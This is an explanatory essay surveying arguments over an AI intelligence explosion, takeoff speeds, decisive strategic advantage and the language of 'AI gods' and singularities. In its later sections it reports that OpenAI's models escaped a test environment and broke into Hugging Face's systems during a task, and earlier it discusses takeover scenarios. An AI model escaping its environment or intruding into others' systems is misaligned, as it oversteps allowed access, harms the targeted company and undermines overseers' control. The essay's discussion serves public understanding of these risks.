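*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes intelligence from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. People can do far more today than they could 10,000 years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better tools, knowledge and institutions. People will also have AI tools in future, so an AI would be competing with groups of people who use AI. An AI also cannot get everything it needs by thinking, since even if it designs a better power station, building it still takes land, money, a permit and a construction crew.

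Chollet had made a similar point about individuals. He wrote that if intelligence brought proportionate power, people with exceptional IQs would solve problems nobody else could and take over the world, but they do not. Yudkowsky replied that all human brains share nearly the same design, and that Einstein's was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than anyone else's. By Chollet's reasoning, a chimpanzee who had met only the smartest chimpanzees could conclude that no human would ever walk on the Moon.

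The reply shows that the inference from human geniuses fails, but not how much power extra intelligence would bring. Humans had roughly their present brains for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone reached the Moon, and they spent most of that time accumulating knowledge and tools. An AI would start with the accumulated knowledge, which is a large advantage, but it would have to get control of the tools from people or build its own. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is therefore still a valid objection to inferring "all-powerful" directly from "vastly more intelligent".

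Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that chess, where machines have left people far behind, is unusual. In many tasks, they say, chance limits performance, and trained people are already near the limit. One of their examples is predicting political events such as elections. Suppose the best possible forecaster would be right 75% of the time, because the rest depends on things nobody can know in advance. If good human forecasters are right 72% of the time, an AI can gain at most three percentage points, however much computation it has. They expect a similar ceiling on persuading people to act against their own interests. That is less convincing, since no comparable calculation shows how persuasive a speaker can be.

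Even a small edge can matter if an AI can exploit it many times. A trader with a 52% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent, even-money bets can expect to finish about 400 bets ahead, and has less than a one-in-10,000 chance of ending with a loss. The same edge matters much less in a one-time decision, such as whether to start a war. Ceilings like these leave room for AI to outperform people in most domains, but make it unlikely that AI would vastly outperform them in every one.

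### Problems that barely respond to computation

Weather is a chaotic system, which means that tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. The forecast then stays useful for

T = 2 days × log₂(E/e)

where e is the error in the starting measurements and E is the largest error that still leaves a useful forecast. Measurements that are 1,000 times better add about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Measurements a million times better add about 40 days. Forecasting a whole year further ahead would require them to be about 10^55 times better.

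The real atmosphere may be even harder to predict. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones, so each refinement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. Estimates of the limit for forecasting day-to-day weather are often around two weeks. More computation can improve the model of the atmosphere, but it can only partly make up for missing measurements.

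Other problems are hard even for someone with perfect information. Suppose a planner has to choose the best combination from a list of projects that affect one another, and the only method is to check every combination. Each project is either in or out, so adding one doubles the work. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second takes about 13 days for 50 projects. A computer a million times faster can handle 70 projects in about the same time, because 20 doublings multiply the work by roughly a million. For 100 projects, the faster computer would take about 40 million years.

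This calculation assumes that there is no shortcut. For many problems of this kind, computer scientists know of no method that is fast in every case, and most suspect that none exists, although nobody has proved it. But real cases are often easier than the worst case. In 2006 a team that included the mathematician William Cook found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that no route was shorter, without checking every route. A planner would usually be happy with a solution within 1% of the best, which can take far less computation to find.

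An AI also needs only to do better than people, who face the same limits. A general with a good plan can defeat one with a poor plan even if neither can calculate the perfect plan, and an AI that cannot predict a storm a month ahead can still build a sea wall. The arithmetic of chaos and search shows that no number of chips would let a machine predict or solve everything, but Genewein and colleagues do not expect such a machine. The examples of chaos and search are a stronger argument against the claim that extra computation is enough, because a thousandfold increase in computing power helps very little where better measurements or a new method are needed.

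### Sceptical predictions that failed

Sceptics have a poor record when they name something specific that AI will not do:

- In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would not be only a chess player, because it would need general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 and could do nothing else.
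- In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. By 2023, chatbots trained mainly on text could answer such questions.
- In June 2024 Chollet told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would score 80% within a year on ARC, his test of unfamiliar visual puzzles. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's usual cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet called the result surprising and said that intuitions about AI would need updating.

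These failed predictions make it harder to doubt that AI will exceed people in many more domains, but they don't all support the idea of a single ladder. Hofstadter wrongly expected excellence at chess to require general intelligence, and Deep Blue's narrowness is what Kelly and Chollet would have predicted. Reed (2026) similarly argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not be sufficient for superintelligence in general. The failed predictions are also weak evidence about chaos, bottlenecks or the difficulty of finding new ideas, because they concerned what AI could do, not how quickly it would improve.

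On speed, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* reviews the philosophers' criticisms and concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable. It still finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change AI's abilities enough to matter for safety. That seems a fair judgement of Thorstad's argument, which is strongest against growth through many orders of magnitude and weakest against a short burst.

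Other critics dispute the idea that all this would produce one system. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the picture of a single mind lifting itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong" and compare AI with earlier major transitions in evolution. Yudkowsky had said in his reply to Chollet that it matters little whether there are a hundred agents or one, if together they behave like a single agent with a goal. A million copies working for one company might meet that condition, but systems owned by a dozen rival companies probably would not.

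## The view that AI will become very powerful without an explosion

People can expect AI to far exceed human ability and still reject the idea of a sudden leap or a single godlike system. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that machines could speed up the economy enormously but that no one project would capture the gains. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects less powerful systems to transform the world before the most powerful ones arrive. The economics writer Noah Smith thinks even steady progress would produce something godlike.

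### The 2008 debate

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on their shared blog whether AI would go "foom", meaning improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, with a summary by Kaj Sotala.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the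 early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson thought early movers had gained less from each major advance in history, partly because information spread more easily. The first humans with the key improvements in the brain replaced almost all rival lineages. When farming spread, invading farmers supplied only about 20–50% of the later population in the places he looked at, because the locals copied them. Western Europe began the Industrial Revolution, and he estimated that its share of the world's descendants grew by a factor of less than 2.5.

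Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools left the most important part of the process, the engineers' brains, unchanged. If a team produces only 1% of the progress it relies on, becoming 50% more productive speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. A tool that was itself a mind could take over the work outsiders had been doing, and much more of each improvement would then feed into the next. Yudkowsky also doubted that a crowd could keep up with one large mind, because a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees together can't match a human.

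The two also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson put more weight on content (what a mind knows and knows how to do) than on architecture (its basic design). He compared a mind to New York, which few residents would leave for a new city with better roads and subways. He thought that because content builds up gradually and people can share it, a single project is less likely to get far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky thought a good architecture could learn most of its content from raw data, much as a baby does.

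Hanson and Yudkowsky each got some things right. Hanson expected computer emulations of human brains to come before hand-designed AI, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out. Today's language models also learn from raw text with a fairly simple design, which fits Yudkowsky's view. But they need vast amounts of human writing, and important ideas have spread between companies, which fits Hanson's view better. For example, Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and their competitors built on it.

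How far a leading AI project can pull ahead depends on where its ideas come from. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage) considers a project that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public sources. When general progress speeds up, the project's lead grows slightly when measured in ideas but shrinks when measured in time. If progress becomes ten times faster, a rival three years behind can make those three years of progress in less than four months.

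The result reverses if the leader makes nearly all its own progress and keeps it secret. A research team running 1,000 times faster than people would gain almost three years of working time from a one-day lead. AI companies still buy chips and electricity from outsiders, so they are far from self-sufficient. But if AI takes over most research on a company's software, the company will depend less on everyone else's ideas, and Hanson's argument will weaken.

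### Christiano's slightly worse AI

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) revived the case for gradual change without relying on brain emulations. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history.

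He reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would produce almost as much growth and military power as the stronger one would. The most powerful systems would therefore arrive in a world that weaker ones had already transformed. Investors would also have a reason to fund the weaker system first. If someone can raise $10 billion for an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising $5 billion six months earlier for one that could transform it, because the owner would have six months of enormous profits.

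In a 2021 exchange with Christiano about the essay, Yudkowsky disputed the inference that a slightly worse AI would have only a slightly smaller effect. He accepted that there would be precursors, but argued that they could have far less impact. He pointed out that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions, and that chimpanzees share most of our brain design but have not got 10% of the way to the Moon.

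Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will look for useful abilities at every stage, so they should find them earlier and improve them more steadily. Yudkowsky answered that, whatever evolution selected for, a fairly small change to a brain opened up a huge range of new abilities, and AI developers might come across a similar change.

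He also compared self-improvement with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. A tiny difference in the average number of new neutrons each one produces leads to a vast difference in the result. A reaction that starts with a million neutrons has about 45 left after 10,000 generations if that average is 0.999, and about 22 billion if it is 1.001.

How suddenly this would happen with AI depends on how long each generation takes. Neutron generations last a tiny fraction of a second, whereas Chan and colleagues put large training runs at three months or more. If each three-month generation were 50% more capable than the last, capability would grow about fivefold in a year. People would have some time to notice, but much less if an AI could greatly improve itself without a new training run. As the chain reaction shows, Christiano's conclusion does not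 follow automatically from the existence of a slightly worse AI. But the example does not establish that AI will cross such a threshold in days.

### Many minds

Like Hanson, Evans and colleagues describe progress as spread across a large community. They argued in March 2026 that intelligence has always grown through new forms of social organisation. Language let people build on the knowledge of earlier generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that no member could do alone. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy. They expect billions of people and eventually trillions of AI agents to work together in shifting groups, which they compare to a growing city.

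Part of their evidence comes from earlier work, with other researchers, on how two individual models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reason through a problem before answering. The models' reasoning often resembled a conversation among speakers with different views who question and correct one another. When the researchers deliberately encouraged such conversation, accuracy on hard problems improved, which they took as evidence that the conversation caused the improvement. They also report that training a model only to get correct answers makes this behaviour more common.

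The finding supports the claim that argument helps reasoning. It is weaker evidence that power will be spread among many systems, because all the voices in the conversation come from one model with one owner. A single company could run a million agents that argue with each other and still act together against its competitors. Having many minds also does not make progress slow. Evans and colleagues say "the intelligence explosion is already here", although they use the phrase more loosely than Good did. They object to the idea of a single mind, and they could be right about that even if AI capability rose very quickly.

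### Smith on steady progress

In November 2026 Smith argued that people were paying too much attention to the possibility of an explosion. He had published a guest post by Ramez Naam, who thinks diminishing returns make an explosion unlikely soon, but Smith's own argument does not depend on Naam being right.

Smith points out that nobody calls AI's three-year rise in mathematics an intelligence explosion. He expects progress at the current rate to make AI superhuman in most domains within a fairly small number of years, and robots to follow. AI would then "basically look like a god within our lifetimes", even without accelerating self-improvement.

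He also doubts that slowing AI down would do much about an explosion. If a certain level of capability triggers one, halving the pace of progress might move the date from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He does not think governments could stop progress completely, or that human safety researchers could keep up once an explosion began.

Smith is right that an enormous change does not require accelerating growth, because steady doubling adds up quickly. But his forecast assumes that the present rate will last and will extend to work where success is harder to check than in mathematics. Even if the forecast is correct, an AI could be "superhuman in most domains" without being "like a god".

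### How a gradual path would look from inside

Even gradual progress could take only a few years. In a report for Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, Tom Davidson estimated the time between AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute, a measure that combines computation with the quality of algorithms. His model's median estimate was three years. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimated, it would take four years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* explains how AI could do more of the research at each stage, making the later stages much shorter than the early ones.

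Even steady improvement in AI would feel sudden to many people. Smith points out that companies usually wait until a technology is useful enough to pay for itself, then adopt it quickly. Suppose AI gets slightly better at handling insurance claims every month for five years. The claims department may see little change until the AI becomes cheaper than its staff, and then lose most of its work within a year.

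The economy as a whole could hide gradual progress in the same way. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that AI could advance gradually and barely affect output until shortly before it became transformative. The table illustrates this by assuming that AI can replace people perfectly and that human output stays at 1. It shows total output if AI's contribution triples or grows tenfold each year.

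| Year | AI output triples yearly | AI output grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 2.25 |

If AI output triples each year, total output almost doubles over the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output then doubles again in the fifth year, so Christiano would call this a slow takeoff. If AI output grows tenfold each year, the economy expands by only 13% in four years and doubles in the fifth, which he would call a fast takeoff. AI output grows at a constant rate in both columns, so his definition measures how quickly AI reaches the economy, and we can learn little from it about whether AI capability ever jumped.

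In a reply to the same post, a writer who was apparently Christiano raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Most of the fast takeoffs he had in mind were close to the boundary between fast and slow, and he gave a sudden jump less than a 10% chance. He suggested watching AI revenue. If it reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI became transformative, a slow takeoff would be very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how one valued investment in AI.

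World output is also a poor early test because normal growth today fits both Yudkowsky's view and a slow takeoff that has not started yet. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. The time between major improvements and the gap between the best system and its rivals are better signs. In a local explosion, improvements would come faster and faster at one company while its competitors fell behind. On a gradual path with many participants, competitors would stay close, and customers would be paying for AI that did a large share of the world's work well before anyone had a superintelligence.

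### Whether gradual progress is safer

If AI improves gradually, people have time to study failures in systems they can still control. Several companies or countries are also more likely to have AI of similar strength, so that none can easily dominate the rest.

Yudkowsky warned that even if no single AI pulled ahead of the others, AIs as a group might leave people behind, and they might all benefit from getting rid of slow, defenceless humans. Hanson replied that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and would find it hard to coordinate an attack on humanity without damaging those institutions. His argument has some force, but colonial courts often enforced contracts among settlers while doing little to protect the indigenous people whose land the settlers took.

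Warning time also helps only if people use it. Yudkowsky's example was Covid, which came in fairly predictable waves, yet he thought governments still let regulators work at their usual pace and failed to build enough vaccine factories. The European Union's AI Act, proposed in April 2021, did not enter into force until August 2024, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models along the way.

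Suppose another law takes three years to come into effect. If the AI workforce doubles every year, it will be eight times as large by then. If it doubles every two months, it will be about 260,000 times as large. Slowing that to a doubling every four months would make it only 512 times as large. In his examples, Smith counts only the years by which a slowdown postpones an explosion, so he leaves out this benefit. His doubts about whether anyone could slow AI down at that stage still apply.

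Evans and colleagues want governments to use AI to supervise AI. For example, a labour department could use an AI system to check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination. It could examine decisions much faster than human inspectors, but officials would first have to buy it, test it and give it legal authority. If that took two years and companies replaced their models every three months, they would have replaced them eight times before the system started work.

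## Why some researchers call talk of an AI god or a singularity sensational

Smith could have argued for steady progress without saying that AI would look like a god, and many researchers wish people would avoid such words. They complain that "god" and "singularity" are vague, sound religious, help companies raise money and distract from the harm AI already does. Some of these critics also reject the forecast, but others expect AI to become extremely powerful and object only to the words.

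### How "god" entered the debate

Good and Vinge wrote of gods mostly for specialists. The phrase "God-like AI" reached a much larger audience in April 2023, when the *Financial Times* published the essay *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (Hogarth, 2023). Hogarth felt that the usual term, AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly AI that can do any task a person can), was too bland. He defined god-like AI as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He wrote that nobody had built one and that it was very hard to predict when anybody would.

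This definition requires less than the name suggests. The machine doesn't have to know everything or outperform all of humanity together. Hogarth also quotes Ke Jie, the Go champion who lost to DeepMind's program AlphaGo in 2017 and said it had become "like a god of Go". Ke meant that it played one board game better than any person. The word "god" in Hogarth's essay therefore describes both a program that could only play Go and a machine that could end the human race.

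One reader on the web forum LessWrong called the phrase "AI god" sensationalist and said it gave critics an easy target. Another thought it a short, accurate way to say that a machine has powers traditionally attributed to gods. But people disagree about what those powers are, which weakens this defence. Zeus could be fooled by other gods, for example, whereas the God of the Bible knows everything. Someone who pictures an all-knowing god will imagine a machine that Genewein and colleagues expressly rule out.

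Hogarth had invested in the industry he was warning about, backing more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic. In June 2023 the British government chose him to chair what became its Frontier AI Taskforce. A slowdown might have cost him money, but strict rules can also protect established companies from newcomers, so it's unclear which way his investments would have biased him.

Within a week of the essay, Elon Musk told Fox News that Google's co-founder Larry Page had wanted to build "basically a digital god". Musk had just set up a rival AI company. Journalists use this language too. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat opened an interview with an AI forecaster by asking whether people would merge with "some kind of machine god" or be destroyed by their own creation (Douthat, 2025, *The Forecast for 2027?*).

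### Jensen Huang's objection

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, gave the best-known rejection of the idea on the No Priors podcast in January 2026, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. He described a god AI as one with a supreme understanding of human language, genomes, molecules, proteins and physics. He did not think any researcher had any reasonable ability to create one, and suggested that it might arrive some day on a biblical or galactic timescale. He also thought respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world.

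Hogarth agreed that god-like AI did not exist, so his disagreement with Huang is over the timescale. In his reported remarks, Huang gives no argument for expecting such a long one. He also describes god-like AI differently from Hogarth, since an AI could understand every science supremely well and still have no way to transform the world without people's help.

Huang has a commercial interest in this debate. Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips that AI companies use, so it profits when they believe that more computation will bring them superintelligence. But fear of superintelligence could lead governments to restrict AI, which would hurt Nvidia's sales. Huang said that anyone who wanted to take the idea of one gigantic, monolithic AI that far "should just stop everything". Nvidia would also rather have many competing customers than one that has made the others irrelevant. It would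 therefore do very well if useful AI tools became widespread and none of them became an AI god.

Huang returned to the subject that spring, accusing fellow chief executives of thinking they knew everything, as Ma (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*. He was criticizing predictions that AI would threaten humanity's existence, destroy democracy or eliminate half of all entry-level jobs. Huang worried that such talk would scare students away from software engineering just when the United States needed more engineers. That is a reason to speak carefully to students, but it has no bearing on whether the predictions are true.

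### The singularity announcements of 2026

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*. In July, Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Musk wrote much the same on X, replying to a post about recent advances, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. All three lead organisations competing to build the most capable AI.

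The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, answered that as far as he knew none of them had defined the term. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, therefore tried several definitions himself:

- Technology grows beyond human control. Marcus replies that people can still switch AI off. A person at OpenAI launched the test that led to the break-in, and the company's ordinary safeguards were not in place.
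- People merge with AI through implants in the brain, as Kurzweil expects. This has not happened.
- Nobody can see into the future any more. Marcus doesn't think we have reached that point.
- A machine far surpasses every human, as Good imagined. Marcus once chose ten tasks for a bet about AI with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and by his count today's AI can do no more than two of them.

Marcus is clearly right about the implants. His point about control matters less for an intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a company that could shut the system down at any moment but chose not to. His tally of tasks would also be more convincing from someone with no stake in the bet. He adds that some employers who cut staff because they expected AI to replace them are now rehiring. This suggests that AI disappointed those employers, but it doesn't show whether AI is speeding up AI research.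 Marcus does not rule out superintelligence, though he thinks it most likely won't come this decade.

Another critic, Brian Jackson of the advisory firm Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that in a singularity AI would set its own goals, be able to sustain itself, and escape control. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, but they were trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

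Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, explain that an AI agent's goal is stored outside the model and that the surrounding software has to feed it back in at every step. They think headlines about an agent "going rogue" make the technology sound grander than it is and excuse OpenAI's engineering. They are right that OpenAI was responsible, but the models did break through a real company's defences, which is evidence of their ability.

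Altman's version of the singularity is the hardest to test. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he describes a gradual change in which each new ability soon becomes routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that any new ability could then count as a sign that the singularity has come. The Week also quotes Bostrom, who compares it to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the point of no return without noticing. If Bostrom is right, Altman could not tell from the way things look today that we have crossed that point. Bostrom sees only the "first stirrings" of AI improving itself. He says using one of today's systems is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day, because these systems do not keep learning.

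People can make a checkable claim without using the word. Altman could have said, for example, that OpenAI's research was moving three times as fast as two years earlier, mainly because AI was doing more of it. Outsiders could then have asked how he measured speed and how much of the gain came from extra staff or chips. Chan and colleagues describe an intelligence explosion as years of advances arriving within months, which can be checked in the same way. Marcus's complaint about definitions therefore applies strongly to the announcements of 2026 but only weakly to the more careful forecasts.

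### Can anyone refute the claim?

In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, O'Shaughnessy (2023) argues that superintelligence can be neither proven nor disproven. He notes that officials face the same difficulty when they consider whether China will invade Taiwan. But he thinks they are less equipped to judge claims about AI, because investors and the media reward hype.

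James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, writes in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* that since at least the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades. He thinks the date is always close enough to justify huge investments and far enough away that no one has to answer for the prediction.

Waiting can't refute the claim that superintelligence will exist some day unless the claim comes with a date. *Making AI Inevitable* recounts a dated forecast by the American historian Henry Adams, who noticed how quickly coal output was doubling and extended the pattern to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest, and he was wrong.

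Forecasts that come with a probability are harder to score, because a single miss doesn't refute them. Take the low end of Clark's forecast, a 60% chance that an AI system could build its successor unaided by the end of 2028, and suppose that a sceptic says 10%. The two possible outcomes would count as evidence as follows:

- If it happens, Clark gave the outcome six times the probability that the sceptic did.
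- If it doesn't happen, the sceptic gave that outcome a 90% chance and Clark gave it 40%, a ratio of 2.25 to 1.

An observer who had found the forecaster and the sceptic equally credible should then put about 69% on the sceptic's view. After three misses of this kind on unrelated questions, the figure would be about 92%. A forecaster can stay credible after one miss, but not if the misses continue. The main problem is when a forecaster keeps moving the date and nobody records the old dates.

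The research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers in 2022 and again in 2023 when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task. The 2023 estimate was 13 years earlier than the 2022 estimate. Both dates could be wrong, but the forecasts moved closer over that period, not further away as O'Sullivan's picture of a retreating horizon would suggest.

### The comparison with religion

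Several critics in *Making AI Inevitable* accuse Kurzweil of religious argument, and they can cite many of his own statements. When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." He also calls the singularity our "destiny" and expects intelligence to spread from Earth until it saturates the universe.

Critics say similar things about Yudkowsky. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science journalist John Horgan gives Yudkowsky's views as an example of smart people believing things he finds preposterous. His other example is the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. O'Sullivan compares the writings of Yudkowsky's circle to medieval theology. He considers them brilliant and intricate but unconnected to how anyone built AI, though he concedes that they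 helped clarify questions about controlling AI that later proved useful.

The comparison fits Kurzweil's talk of destiny. Past improvements in computer chips may suggest that chips will keep improving, but they cannot show that the universe has a purpose. The comparison fits Chalmers much less well, because he named conditions under which his conclusion would fail. Chan and colleagues likewise list frictions that could prevent an explosion, and readers can investigate each of them.

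A prediction can also sound religious and still be correct. People prayed for centuries to be saved from plague, and doctors can now cure most cases with antibiotics. *Conversation among Cade Metz, Michael Vassar, Jessica Taylor* responds to a newspaper article that presented these ideas as a techno-religion. It argues that immortality and superintelligence remind people of religion and so lack credibility from the start, whether or not they turn out to be real.

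There is still reason to be cautious about talk of an AI god. Someone who hopes a machine will save them from death has a strong motive to believe it will arrive in time, and someone who fears extinction may find it just as hard to think calmly about the odds. The word "god" can strengthen either feeling. It can also make the outcome seem beyond anyone's choice. This is the main worry of O'Sullivan, who takes executives' claim that nobody can stop progress as a message to the public that nobody can stop the executives themselves.

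### Who gains from the claim

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks companies talk this way because they have made big investments that have to pay off. In Barfield (2025), *Startups and academics clash*, an article for the news agency AFP, he says these companies tell the public that AI is so dangerous that only they can be trusted to run it, and that the public ends up dependent on them.

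O'Sullivan makes the same accusation in more detail. He writes that investors may stop asking about ordinary things like profit if a company is building the last invention humanity will ever need. He supports this with what happened in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned. O'Sullivan concludes that it was all about profit and never about saving humanity. The episode shows that the staff and the company's main investor had more power than the board. But it is poor evidence of what the employees believed, because someone who sincerely expected superintelligence might also have wanted Altman to build it.

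Critics also disagree about who benefits from the warnings. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, says some executives warn of disaster because they want regulations that would keep out new competitors. Huang says the warnings hurt the industry. Both could be right. A $10 million licence would be a minor expense for a giant company but might bankrupt a start-up, and fewer start-ups would mean fewer customers for chips. If people can find selfish motives behind both the warnings and the reassurances, we can't decide which to believe from motives alone.

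Some of the people who warn about AI have little to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 over his fears about the technology, and Yoshua Bengio was a university professor when he began to speak out. O'Sullivan would not accept that this makes academics neutral. He points out that donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, have paid for much of the research on AI risk. Young researchers go where the money and prestige are. This may well explain why the subject has grown so quickly at universities. It is a less plausible explanation for Hinton's warnings, since he was already among the most cited scientists in the world and gave up his job.

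Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the future of AI at Cambridge, suggests a more innocent reason for the gap between companies and universities: researchers who are optimistic about today's methods are more likely to join a company betting on them. On this account, people at AI companies are sincere, but their agreement with one another is weak evidence because most of them were already optimistic before they were hired.

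A speaker's motives affect how much weight their claims deserve. Altman would have reason to announce a singularity whether or not there was one, so his announcement would be weak evidence of one. A published calculation is different because others can check its steps and replace its assumptions. Similarly, doctors examine a drug company's trials closely because the company wants the drug to succeed, but they don't assume that the drug doesn't work.

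### Attention to present harms

O'Sullivan also believes that talk of machine gods turns attention away from the people AI affects now, an objection that would hold even if superintelligence were on its way. In Amazon's warehouses, he writes, handheld devices dictate workers' movements and monitor their bathroom breaks. Moderators, many of them in poor countries, watch videos of violence and child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter them out. As one example of this diverted attention, he cites the British taskforce that Hogarth chaired, which concentrated on extreme risks that had not yet materialised.

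O'Shaughnessy worries about the same thing and gives examples from Washington. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with AI companies that applied only to models more powerful than any then available. Altman told Congress that his proposed licences were not meant for what existing models could do, and he brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. O'Shaughnessy also expects fear of superintelligence to make costly policies look reasonable. Requiring developers to get a licence before training an advanced system, for example, would be hard on small companies. Such fear also moves decisions into national security meetings, where civil rights groups are not represented.

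The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants who read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence became more worried about that threat, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the larger concern. This is good evidence that the public can worry about both kinds of risk at once. It is weaker evidence about governments, because committees have limited time, and the time they spend on extinction leaves less for problems such as the treatment of warehouse workers.

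The record of governments is mixed. O'Sullivan acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act tries to regulate present harms, with a separate part on the risks of the most general models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered civil rights and labour, but reserved its strongest requirements for the largest models. Some measures address both present harms and the risks of more advanced AI. If companies had to report every serious failure of their AI systems, the reports would cover a hiring tool that rejects women as well as an agent that hacks into another company.

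Ó hÉigeartaigh defends spending time on the larger risk. He says that if there were a chance of aliens arriving by 2030, people would spend some time planning for it. Few critics would object to spending some time, but they disagree about how much, and the answer depends on how likely superintelligence is.

### What researchers say when someone asks them

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a researcher at Stanford, and colleagues interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers about the future of AI. They chose 92 of the researchers from submissions to two leading conferences, according to *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews*. Gates asked whether AI would ever be able to replace all current human jobs, including those of scientists and chief executives, and if so when. The question did not mention gods or a singularity.

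At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said that it would happen. They gave these dates, and some gave more than one:

| When | Share of the 73 |
|---|---|
| Within 50 years | 32% |
| In 50 to 200 years | 40% |
| After more than 200 years | 18% |
| Very uncertain | 28% |

Those who thought it would never happen most often said they could not see current progress leading to it. None of the language-processing specialists expected it within 50 years. Eight months later OpenAI released ChatGPT. It was far from able to replace every worker, but it surprised many experts, so working in the field evidently had not made its future easy to predict.

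Gates also asked about the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Fifty-five people called the argument valid at some point, and 40 never did. The objectors mostly gave practical reasons. Some expected developers to solve the problem during their normal work, or to catch faults in testing before release. Others pointed out that people don't do exactly what they are told either. None of these reasons concerns sensational language, and most assume the systems will exist.

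The numbers are rough because Gates did not ask every researcher every question, and one person classified most of the answers without a systematic second check. The conversations may also have influenced what people said. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022), which covers 11 of the interviews, Gates describes presenting reasons for concern to participants.

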